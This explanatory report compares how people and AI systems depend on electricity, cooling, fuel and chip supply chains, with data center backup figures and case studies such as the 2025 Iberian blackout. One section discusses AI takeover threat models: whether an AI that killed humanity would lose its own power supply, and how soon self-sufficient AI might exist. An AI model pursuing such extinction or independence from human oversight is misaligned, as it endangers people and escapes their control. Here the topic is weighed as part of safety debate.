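# How humans and AI systems depend on electricity and supply chains

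## What humans and AI systems each need to keep going

AI systems run on machines that need electricity, cooling and repair around the clock, and new parts every few years. People do nearly all the work of supplying these. Most of the world's eight billion people, in turn, get their food and water through pumps, trucks, refrigerators and factories that would stop without power. Both people and AI systems would be harmed if their supplies stopped, though not at the same speed and probably not to the same degree.

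The comparison matters in debates about AI safety. Some researchers argue that an AI system that needs people to keep its power on has a good reason not to harm them. Others expect robots to take over that work within a decade or so, which would remove that reason. Much of the debate depends on how long humans and AI systems can each keep working after losing an input, which inputs they cannot replace, and how fast automation is changing both.

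### From a file to a power plant

When nobody is using it, an AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a file. The file contains the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone with access to it can copy it like any other file. While dormant, the model uses no power and can do nothing. To produce an answer, a computer has to load the weights and do arithmetic with them. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that one chatbot response takes around 100 trillion calculations. The AI population is all the copies of AI models running at a given time, together with the machines they run on.

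Ordinary processors are too slow for large models, so these models run on accelerators, chips built for the calculations that AI needs. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which costs $25,000 to $40,000 (Fortune, 2026). Engineers pack these chips tightly so that they can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard rack from the chip designer Nvidia that fits 72 GPUs into a cabinet a little over two metres tall. The rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as one in a data center built for other work. These racks are so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors used in older data centers.

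Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Fans cannot remove it fast enough, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a loop of water, which carries it out of the room. Outside, some sites evaporate water in cooling towers, while others blow air over refrigerator coils and reuse most of their water. If the coolant stops flowing, the chips overheat. Less than half of the power that an AI data center consumes reaches the chips, according to Ostrovsky, and cooling takes a significant share of the rest.

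A data center's electricity comes from the public grid, from on-site power plants that feed it directly (called behind-the-meter generation), or from both. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, was designed to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Data centers usually also have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that powers the site in an emergency for the minutes until its generators start. Those generators mostly burn diesel, and the plans for one site in Project Rainier, a group of data centers for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 of them. Turbines and generators still depend on outside supplies of fuel.

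AI systems also need the industry that makes their parts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, puts the lifetime of GPUs at about five to seven years. To make new ones, according to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, miners dig high-purity quartz from specialized mines, factories turn it into silicon wafers, and lithography machines etch the wafers into chips. Only a few firms can do each step, AI Impacts notes, and they are scattered across the world. Much of what their engineers know has never been written down. Pumps, transformers and turbines have their own suppliers.

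### Bodies and data centers in the same units

The human list is shorter: air, water, food, warmth and other people.

Air is the most urgent human need. The medical review *Epidemiology, clinical aspects, and management of pediatric drowning* puts the time from distress in the water to cardiac arrest at a few minutes. People buried in snow can survive slightly longer. In Swiss accident records summarized in *Emergency care for avalanche buried patients*, the survival rate for people with head and chest under the snow was 93% for up to 15 minutes, but only about 30% at 35 minutes.

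According to *The physiology of survival* (Tipton and Montgomery, 2025), a person resting in comfortable air needs to drink about one litre a day. Someone walking in the heat may need four litres or more, and can die in as little as three days without any water. Complete starvation usually kills within 40 to 60 days. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a hunger strike in Germany, gives a longer average of two to three months for people of normal weight who keep drinking. How long a person survives depends on their condition at the start.

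People also need warmth. The one-litre figure assumes air at 26 to 28 °C, and over most of the planet, staying warm takes clothes, a shelter or a fire. A starving person who shivers can use up the liver's store of carbohydrate in 24 hours, even at rest. People need each other too, since infants can't survive alone, adults can manage alone only for a while, and no population lasts without births. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

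Tipton and Montgomery give a person's average energy use as about 2,400 kilocalories a day with normal activity. A kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the body uses 2,400 × 4,184 ÷ 86,400, or about 116 watts. At rest, it uses 1,400 kilocalories a day, or about 68 watts. A reasonable round figure is 100 watts, the same as an old-fashioned light bulb.

A data center running on one gigawatt, or a billion watts, uses as much power as ten million human bodies. One Nvidia rack uses as much as a thousand, and each GPU in it, counting its share of the rack's other hardware, uses as much as about fourteen.

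The largest data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware alone. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, normally adds 20% for cooling and other overhead at Amazon's sites, for a total of about 1,240 megawatts. It puts data centers' average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, so New Carlisle would draw 750 to 1,000 megawatts on average, as much as 7.5 to 10 million human bodies.

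Epoch AI estimates that powering every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. That equals the metabolism of 300 million people, or under 4% of the roughly 800 gigawatts that all human bodies use. The share is rising fast. Ostrovsky calculates that if the trend holds, AI data centers in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, as much power as a billion human bodies use.

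This comparison sets electricity against food, but a gas plant burns two or three watts' worth of gas for every watt of electricity it sends out. It also understates how much energy people in rich countries use, because it counts only what their bodies burn. The city of Seattle, which has roughly 800,000 residents, uses about one gigawatt of electricity on average, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1,250 watts per resident, including shops and offices, and more than twelve times what their bodies burn. One gigawatt is therefore equivalent to the food energy that keeps ten million people alive, or to the electricity used by one medium-sized American city.

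### Four things that "depends on" can mean

The statement that people and AI both depend on electricity is true and nearly useless, because "depends" has at least four meanings here.

The weakest form of dependence is needing something. A car needs tyres and will eventually stop without them, but the word "needs" doesn't indicate when.

How much a system needs an input is separate from how quickly losing that input does harm. A desktop computer and a laptop need electricity equally, but when unplugged, the desktop shuts off at once while the laptop runs for hours on its battery. The laptop has more endurance, which is the length of time a system keeps working after it loses an input.

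Dependence also varies with how easily a supply can be replaced. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) defines A's dependence on B as growing with how much A wants what B provides, and shrinking as A becomes able to get it elsewhere. In his example, a home builder who needs a loan depends heavily on a lender if it is the only one in town, and much less if other lenders are willing. The cost of the alternative also matters, so a ruinously expensive substitute does little to reduce dependence.

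The last meaning concerns the ability to deny someone else an input. A landlord who controls the boiler can leave a tenant cold in January. Emerson writes this as P<sub>AB</sub> = D<sub>BA</sub>, meaning that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. A has this power because A can grant or withhold what B wants. Emerson was writing about people and groups, which have goals. A data center can run out of electricity whether or not it has goals, but it makes sense to speak of having power over an AI system only if the system pursues goals.

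Those who supply an input cannot always withhold it. A city needs farmers, for example, but no single farmer can starve it. Cutting off a supply usually requires control of a bottleneck, and Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe how states use one. Some points in the world's economic networks have far more connections than others, and a state with legal authority over such a hub can cut its adversaries off, which they call the chokepoint effect. When the United States brought back its sanctions on Iran in 2018, it could threaten even foreign firms with no presence in the United States, largely because of its central place in global finance. Authority over a hub was not always enough. The United States and its allies could shut others out of the financial messaging system, but the United States could not do the same with the internet because it lacked the domestic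 institutions to order it.

Accelerators show how much the four meanings can differ. A data center needs accelerators, but it can run for years on the ones it has. It has very few other places to buy them, and a government may block the next shipment.

### Minutes, years, decades

A power loss stops AI systems within minutes to days, depending on their batteries, generators and stored diesel. A loss of replacement parts takes effect over months to years. Some machines break before the end of their expected lifetime, so attrition, the share that fails permanently each year, reduces the number of working machines from the start. Building a new data center also takes months to years. About two years is normal, though the AI company xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 data center in 122 days.

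In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge would have vanished with the staff. This is an informed guess, and no one has tested it.

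The human body can survive without the things it needs for minutes to a few months, depending on the need. Longer timescales matter to people indirectly, through the equipment that brings them food and water.

| Input lost | What stops first for people | What stops first for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Consciousness, then the heart (minutes) | Nothing in the computers, though gas turbines and diesel engines need oxygen |
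| Water | Blood circulation (about three days to a week) | Evaporative cooling |
| Food | Strength, then the organs (weeks to about three months) | Nothing, until the staff are too weak to work |
| Electricity | Water pumps, refrigeration, hospital equipment; a healthy body carries on | The calculations, once batteries and generators run out (minutes to days) |
| Warmth for bodies, cooling for chips | Normal body temperature (hours in severe cold) | The chips, which overheat and switch off (minutes) |
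| Spare parts and new chips | Power and water systems, as equipment breaks (months to years) | Single machines, then whole sites (months to years) |
| Other people | Care of infants and the sick; in the end, births | Repairs and fuel deliveries |

### The asymmetry and the case against it

The claim of asymmetry, in its simplest form, is that AI cannot run without people, while people can live without AI. AI Impacts argues that AI systems need an electric grid, which depends on people to run the power plants and to replace the countless parts that can break. On this view, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. People, however, lived without AI, and without electricity, for nearly all of their time on Earth. They are also hard to wipe out. Vermeer calculates in Scientific American that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and an AI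 trying to cause human extinction would have to keep itself running while it hunted for the survivors. The claim is only about the survival of the species, so it could be true even if a long power cut would kill billions.

One objection is that all this describes how the work is organized now, and automation is changing that. In Emerson's scheme, the weaker party can even out a relationship by finding another source for what the stronger one provides. For AI, robots that could repair power lines and run chip factories would be such a source. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI, able to maintain and multiply itself even if every human were dead, might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee, in the debate with Cotra, gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. Automation could also shift the balance by making people more dependent, if they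 let software run grids and deliveries and forget how to do the work by hand.

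## How long a data center runs after losing grid power

A data center that loses grid power can usually run for 12 hours to four days on full tanks of diesel, if the backup equipment works, the cooling keeps running and the building is still standing. Each of these conditions has failed at one or more data centers since April 2025.

### From batteries to generators

The UPS batteries take over at once and don't have to last long. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Europe's internet depends on its power grids, gives a typical battery runtime of 5 to 10 minutes. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which keeps turning for 10 to 30 seconds after the power fails, long enough for a diesel engine to start.

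Backup generators start within seconds, according to Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out data center space. Once the generators' voltage is steady, a transfer switch moves the building from the grid to the generators, and the batteries recharge. If a generator fails to start, the batteries usually last long enough for a second attempt.

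A large data center needs many generators. The energy news outlet Latitude Media reports that an Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, has 93 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, about 230 megawatts in total.

Any part of this chain can fail. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, surveys operators every year about their outages. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that power problems caused 45% of operators' most recent significant outages in 2025, down from 54% in 2024 but still the most common cause. Asked to name up to three root causes of their power-related outages, 39% of operators named the UPS, 34% the transfer switch and 28% the generators.

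Uptime doesn't expect grid failure to be a primary cause, because a site with working backup should keep running. The figures therefore mostly describe failures of a site's own equipment. They don't give the chance that a generator will fail when needed, which would require counting successful starts too. The samples are also small, with 96 operators answering the first question and 129 the second.

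In 2025, half of operators reported a significant outage in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. But generators, transformers and switching equipment are now scarce, and some owners buy them second-hand or from unproven suppliers. Donnellan and colleagues think this has contributed to several failures.

### Fuel stored divided by fuel burned

Once the generators are running, endurance is a simple division:

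endurance in hours = gallons of fuel stored ÷ gallons burned per hour

A large diesel generator burns about 0.07 gallons for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. A site that draws 500 megawatts, or 500,000 kilowatts, therefore burns about 35,000 gallons an hour. To run for 48 hours, it needs about 1.68 million gallons (6.4 million litres). A typical tanker truck holds around 8,000 gallons, so the site needs about 210 truckloads.

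| Endurance of a 500-megawatt site | Diesel needed (gallons) | Tanker loads |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 420,000 | 53 |
| 24 hours | 840,000 | 105 |
| 48 hours | 1,680,000 | 210 |
| 96 hours | 3,360,000 | 420 |

Uptime's Tier Standard, which many operators follow, requires only 12 hours of fuel at the site's full design load. Higher tiers require more spare equipment but no more fuel. Shreedhar and colleagues cite one giant cloud operator that reports up to 48 hours of backup. Latitude Media puts the upper end for diesel backup at 96 hours. Equinix says its generators can run for days or even weeks, though running for weeks presumably requires fuel deliveries. One to four days is a fair guess for a large, well-equipped site, but operators publish few figures.

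The same tank lasts longer if the site draws less power. A tank that lasts 12 hours at full capacity would last 15 to 20 hours at the usual 60–80%. Switching off three quarters of that load could make the fuel last roughly four times as long.

How much backup fuel a data center needs depends on how long the blackout lasts. Shreedhar and colleagues list eight grid failures that official investigators have documented, and in four of them some customers were without power for more than 12 hours: Italy in 2003, Texas in February 2021, Ukraine since October 2022, and Spain and Portugal in 2025. The last customer in Italy waited a little over 18 hours, and some in Texas waited four days. In the worst-hit parts of Ukraine, Russian attacks have at times left people with a few hours of electricity a day. A 48-hour fuel tank would have been enough for Italy, Spain and Portugal but not for the worst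 of the Texas blackout, and no ordinary tank is enough for Ukraine. These are all famous failures, and most power cuts are much shorter.

Once its tanks are empty, a site depends on its refuelling contract. The 500-megawatt site would need 105 tankers a day, or about one every 14 minutes. A contract that works well when one site loses power may help little in a regional outage, because neighbouring sites would be calling the same suppliers. Virginia, the world's largest data center market, had permitted 27 gigawatts of data center generators by the end of 2025, according to Latitude Media. If half of that capacity ran at full load, it would burn nearly 23 million gallons a day, or more than 2,800 tanker loads.

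Diesel has also become more expensive. Uptime Institute's April note *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reports that the conflicts in the Middle East had raised prices by up to 40% in the United States and up to 80% elsewhere. Higher prices make it more expensive to keep tanks full and run generators for long periods. In Uptime's 2026 survey, only 65% of operators said their risk assessments covered fuel supplies.

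### When the chips have power but no cooling

The batteries that back up a data center's computers don't always power its cooling pumps and chillers. Most liquid-cooled installations have no dedicated backup power for cooling, according to Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*. When the grid fails, the batteries in those installations keep the chips running at full power, but the coolant stops flowing.

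When liquid cooling stops, a powerful chip can reach its temperature limit in under a second, according to Vertiv, and then shuts itself down to avoid damage. Nearby memory, power regulators and storage may lack this protection and keep heating up. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) likewise says dense AI systems have only seconds before they overheat. Both companies sell equipment that prevents this, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the short time makes sense because the metal plate on a chip holds very little liquid and the chip produces heat continuously.

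Racks can run longer if the pumps still work and only the chillers outside have failed, because the water in the pipes can absorb some of the heat. A rack that draws 140 kilowatts warms 100 litres of water by 1 °C every three seconds. If the pipes held 500 litres for each rack and the chips could tolerate water 20 °C warmer than normal, the rack could run for about five minutes. A rack drawing a tenth as much power, like those in older data centers, could run for 50 minutes with the same amount of water.

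Operators deal with this mainly by installing spares. Schneider Electric says that in most failures other than leaks, a redundant pump or cooling unit takes over without interruption. An engineer at the data center company NTT says in Data Center Dynamics' *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* that liquid cooling can fail in more ways than air cooling because of its joints and valves. NTT therefore installs at least one more coolant unit than it needs.

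Spare equipment doesn't protect against every mistake. In late 2025, a maintenance error knocked out the chillers at a CyrusOne data center. The resulting outage lasted 11 hours and disrupted trading at CME, one of the world's largest financial exchanges.

### Why AI training sites may have less backup

When a cloud data center fails, its customers notice immediately. AI training runs tolerate interruptions better, because operators save progress regularly and already restart runs when components fail. A power cut loses the work done since the last save and leaves expensive machines idle, but people outside the company may not notice.

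Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a Fairwater AI data center near Atlanta where the GPUs have no uninterruptible power supply (UPS) or on-site generators. Microsoft chose the location for its reliable grid and expects power to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes without it per year. Unless Microsoft has since made other arrangements, those GPUs would lose power almost immediately if the grid failed.

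Microsoft cites lower cost and faster construction as its reasons, and the second may matter more. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw 321 megawatts and puts the cost at $12.2 billion. At Latitude Media's price of roughly $1,000 per kilowatt, diesel generators for that load would cost about $320 million, less than 3% of the total. A UPS would add to this. But when every data center developer is waiting for generators, building without them saves time that Microsoft couldn't easily save by spending more.

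It isn't clear how common this design will become. Donnellan and colleagues write that some large training sites were built quickly with little backup, like cryptocurrency mines, but that newer ones seem to be getting more. Amazon's plans for one Project Rainier site, for example, include 238 generators. Sites that answer users' questions need backup for the same reasons as any cloud service, and Microsoft designed Fairwater to be able to switch between training and other work. Nobody yet has good figures on how often AI sites fail.

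### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The best recent test of backup power was the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. At 12:33 Spanish time, the voltage in southern Spain rose too high and power plants began to disconnect. The failures spread until the peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid and lost its entire supply. Beck Peccoz (2025), in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, a talk on behalf of the Spanish internet exchange ESpanix, says that the grid lost 15 gigawatts in five seconds. Parts of Spain had electricity again by about five in the afternoon, and most people were without it for around ten hours. Engineers took 12 hours to restore the whole Portuguese grid and 16 to restore the Spanish one.

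Most large data centers stayed on. The clearest evidence comes from internet exchanges, where networks pass traffic to one another. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* describes measurements at four of the largest exchanges on the peninsula. Traffic fell by 33–70% within minutes, then settled at about the level of an ordinary night. Millions of people had lost power at home and couldn't get online, while the data centers and routers in the middle of the network ran on batteries and diesel.

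Several hours into the blackout, the diesel generators at one major data center began to fail, and parts of the building lost power. Hohlfeld's team found that the failure at this one building disturbed global internet routing more than the loss of two countries' grids had. The Tier Standard requires 12 hours of fuel, but the blackout lasted 16. Shreedhar and colleagues point out that a Spanish site with the minimum fuel and no deliveries would have shut down four hours before the grid came back.

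Fuel deliveries were hard to get. Suppliers couldn't refill their tanker trucks because petrol stations couldn't pump without electricity, the traffic lights were out and the roads were jammed. A tanker bringing fuel to power a public water company's control centre was stuck in traffic until the police escorted it through. People at a small data center in Madrid with a single generator took fuel from employees' cars, and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power returned.

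Communication failed as well. ESpanix had a satellite phone for such emergencies, but nobody it needed to call had a working phone. One of its member networks still had a connection between two of its sites, so the engineers exchanged messages through the management ports of their routers. ESpanix has since changed its plan so that its executives go to the data center in a power failure.

Stored energy also largely determined which services kept working for the public. Trains, trams, metros, lifts and electronic payments stopped immediately. In Spain, mobile data worked for about two hours and calls for about four. Airports, hospitals, national broadcasters and the water supply kept running throughout, according to Beck Peccoz. A longer blackout would have strained these services too.

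Portugal's four mobile operators all lost power at the same moment, so their outages show how much difference batteries make. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025), an analysis of signal data from users' phones, finds that more than one in three users had no service at the worst point. The share was just over 16% for MEO, nearly 30% for NOS, almost 70% for Vodafone and more than 90% for DIGI. MEO had large battery reserves across its network. DIGI's masts had little battery backup, and its service stayed down for more than a day, probably because a central part of its network had failed too. All four operators conserved battery power by switching off 5G equipment, which uses a lot of power. An AI data center could also make its batteries last longer by switching off some of its accelerators.

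Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 Iberian blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four involved the dangers of improvised light, heat or power, such as fires and carbon monoxide from generators. The full toll was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) uses records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week anyway. It estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after, an increase of 2.4%. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half. It found no clear increase in Portugal.

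The number is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar earlier estimate of 147 for the same three days, but its interval included zero. Over the full week, the increase in Spain is no longer clear, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The weather was also mild. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research on the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States that found non-accidental deaths rose by about 25% and accidental deaths more than doubled.

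### Losing the site instead of the power

The data centers in Spain and Portugal were undamaged, so they could return to normal once the grid did. Amazon's data centers in the Gulf were damaged in March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

On 1 March, a strike on an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates started a fire. The fire department shut off both the grid supply and the generators, so the site could not run on its stored diesel, according to company statements in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that drones hit two sites in the UAE directly and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and the power supply, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

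The company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), kept lengthening its estimate of the recovery time. At first it expected to restore connections within several hours, then said it would take "at least a day". Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that by 3 March AWS was warning of a "prolonged" recovery. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that at the end of April AWS said restoring operations would take several months. In mid-September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that some data could not be recovered.

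AWS had planned for the loss of a building by grouping its data centers into regions, each with at least three separate zones that can take over from one another. But the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, close enough for one attack to reach several. The strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at the same time, and the standard recovery plans stopped working, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain eventually affected several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand.

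Customers with copies of their data elsewhere did much better. AWS said in September that most had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the permanently lost data had existed only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS was still replacing the damaged infrastructure and gave no date for reopening.

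Data centers can be destroyed in peacetime, including by their own backup equipment. In South Korea in 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a government data center. The fire disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of government data.

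## Power plants built for data centers

Diesel generators cover a grid failure of hours or days. Since 2024, developers in the United States have also been building behind-the-meter plants that supply a data center year-round, usually by burning natural gas. A site with its own plant can run through a regional blackout as long as it keeps receiving fuel.

### Why developers stopped waiting for the grid

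Before connecting a large customer, a utility has to study the request and often has to build new lines or transformers. The average wait is four years, according to *Data centers are finding a surprising way to deploy batteries* (Chediak and Ma, 2026). In northern Virginia it can be seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid* by Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects.

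Waiting for power is expensive because the chips earn so much. Microsoft agreed to pay the data center company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts of computing, or $11.6 million a year for each megawatt. A power plant for a one-gigawatt off-grid site typically costs about $5 billion, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. At the Nebius price, the site would bring in that much in about five months. Holbrook and colleagues think a company selling answers from its own AI models could do it in 20 days. Even at the Nebius price, an overpriced plant is attractive if it opens a year sooner.

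Elon Musk's company xAI was an early example. In June 2024 it began bringing gas generators on trailers to Memphis, Tennessee, and by early September its first chips there had power. That data center, Colossus 1, has since connected to the grid. The next one, Colossus 2, is a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border, and its power plant is across the border in Southaven. Mississippi let the turbines there run without an air permit for up to 12 months as temporary equipment. Satellite images in Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* show nearly 60 turbines at the two sites, with a combined capacity of 1.5 gigawatts.

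In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines at Southaven. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is suing over earlier turbines there, accusing xAI, which SpaceX now owns, of running them illegally. A federal court has let the case go ahead, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*.

Many developers plan to rely on their own plants until they can connect to the grid. Meta's gas plant in El Paso, Texas, will run off-grid for its first five years. Amazon is planning a 7.65-gigawatt gas plant in Pecos County, Texas, which could be the largest in the country. The company told Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, that it had designed the site to join the grid later. Some of these temporary plants may become permanent. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a report by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, warns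 that once a plant exists, it may make financial sense to keep running it.

### Keeping the power steady without a grid

When one power station on a grid fails, many others share the load. An off-grid site needs its own spare generators for this, which is one reason developers prefer many small generators to one large turbine. Meta's El Paso plant, for example, will have 813 small generators.

A plant needs spare engines to be as reliable as the grid. Suppose a data center draws 400 megawatts, and each 20-megawatt engine is out of service 3% of the time. With 20 engines, all will be working only 54% of the time. With 22 engines, at least 20 will be working 97% of the time, and with 24 engines, 99.94%. That is about as good as the American grid, whose average availability Holbrook and colleagues put at 99.93%, or six hours of outage a year. Under these assumptions, a site needs about a fifth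 more capacity than it uses.

The 3% is only illustrative, and the calculation also assumes that engines fail independently. That assumption doesn't hold for engines fed by the same pipeline, because all 24 stop if the gas stops.

Real projects often aim for lower availability than the grid provides. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid sites that expect 99% or 99.9% availability and hope to raise it to 99.9% or 99.99% once they have a grid connection. At 99%, a site would be without power for 88 hours a year. Williams, a pipeline company that builds such plants for Meta, says batteries help it reach 99.999%, or about five minutes without power a year. Williams is selling the service, and few of these plants have run long enough for anyone to check that figure.

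Spare engines can't respond fast enough when demand changes in a fraction of a second. In a training run, thousands of chips start and pause their calculations together. At Colossus 1, this made the load jump by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. These swings twist turbine shafts and shorten the turbines' lives. Even the fastest gas engines take about seven seconds to reach full power from zero, while batteries respond in milliseconds. xAI therefore installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings and later added more.

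A grid also supplies inertia and fault current. Inertia comes from heavy spinning machinery, which keeps the frequency from changing too quickly when supply and demand don't match. Fault current is the surge that flows into a short circuit and makes a breaker trip. Turbines and engines can deliver five to ten times their normal current into a fault. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells can deliver only about 1.2 to 2 times theirs, because their electronics limit it, so breakers at a site powered only by them may not trip during a short circuit. Operators can fix this with synchronous condensers, which are large spinning machines that generate no energy, and with inverters that can set the frequency themselves.

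A control system has to coordinate this equipment, matching generation to the load, starting spare units and scheduling battery charging. It also has to keep most turbines above about half their rated output, because below that their emissions rise sharply and may exceed permit limits.

### How much is planned and how much is running

As of October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 behind-the-meter gas plants at American data centers, with over 115 gigawatts of capacity. Only 4.9 gigawatts were operating and 15.8 were under construction, according to Cleanview figures in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

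Other trackers have published quite different totals. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives BloombergNEF's March count, and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) gives its November count. Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (2026) gives the figures from Global Energy Monitor, a research group.

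| Tracker and date | What it counts | Planned or total (GW) | Under construction (GW) | Operating (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, June 2026 | Behind-the-meter plants at US data centers | About 90 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Cleanview, October 2026 | The same, with a new tracker | Over 115 | 15.8 | 4.9 |
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | On-site gas plants worldwide | 114 | About 7.5 | 2 |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | Gas plants proposed alongside data centers worldwide | 181 (165 in the US) | Not given separately | Not given separately |
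| Global Energy Monitor, August 2026 | US gas plants that mainly serve data centers | 189 | 16.9 | Not included |

Global Energy Monitor's total is the highest partly because it includes any plant dedicated to data centers, even one that isn't behind the meter. BloombergNEF's latest total covers other countries and proposals at every stage. The totals also depend on when they were compiled. According to *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026), BloombergNEF was tracking 126 gigawatts of planned on-site gas in August. By November, it had 165 gigawatts for the United States alone.

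Cleanview's figures are hard to compare over time. In October, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and that construction had roughly quadrupled. The published figures rose much more, by a factor of 2.5 for operating plants and 14 for construction. In June, Cleanview counted 1.1 gigawatts of generation as under construction, while about 7.8 gigawatts was planned for data centers under construction. Some of the increase is therefore probably due to a change in what counts as construction.

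The estimates for working plants are closer than they appear. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 gigawatts of American computing hardware by the end of 2026. Adding a fifth for cooling and then another fifth for spare engines brings the generating capacity to about 4.3 gigawatts, close to Cleanview's figure of 4.9.

Plans are much less reliable. Fermi America says its Project Matador in Texas is under construction, but Cleanview found no noticeable building activity in months of satellite images, and the project had no tenant. The Nexus Hubbard campus, also in Texas, has applied for a permit for 5,230 megawatts of generators but has contracted enough gas for only about 750 megawatts. Firm equipment orders are better evidence, and Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of them. But some buyers order turbines without a site for them, hoping to resell them at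 a profit.

Most AI systems still depend on the public grid. Even if all 4.9 gigawatts went to AI, that would supply about a sixth of the 30 gigawatts needed to run every AI chip sold as of 2025, and manufacturers have sold many more since.

### What each kind of plant still needs

A plant behind the meter needs fuel, parts and people to run it. How long it could go without deliveries depends mostly on the fuel.

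| Type of plant | What it needs from outside | How long it runs if fuel deliveries stop | Maintenance and spare parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engines | Pipeline gas | Minutes, plus up to about two hours on large batteries; longer with stored fuel | Partial overhaul after about 2.5 years, major overhaul after 7.5 to 10 |
| Gas turbines | Pipeline gas; water for some models | The same as gas engines | Overhauls after tens of thousands of running hours; long waits for new turbines |
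| Fuel cells | Pipeline gas | The same as gas engines | Replacement of worn cell stacks every few years; nearly all orders go to one maker |
| Solar with batteries | Sunlight, often a grid connection as backup | No fuel to run out; a long spell of bad weather can still stop it | Few moving parts, but batteries and inverters wear out |
| Nuclear | Uranium fuel, plus outside power for normal safety arrangements | Up to 18 to 24 months, depending on the last refuelling | Major work during refuelling shutdowns; specialized parts |

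The two-hour figure comes from Meta's planned 350-megawatt plant in Bowling Green, Ohio. When fully charged, its batteries will hold 678 megawatt-hours, enough to carry the full load for 1.9 hours. Few sites have that much storage for their size. A four-day supply of diesel at a data center could last about fifty times as long as the Bowling Green batteries.

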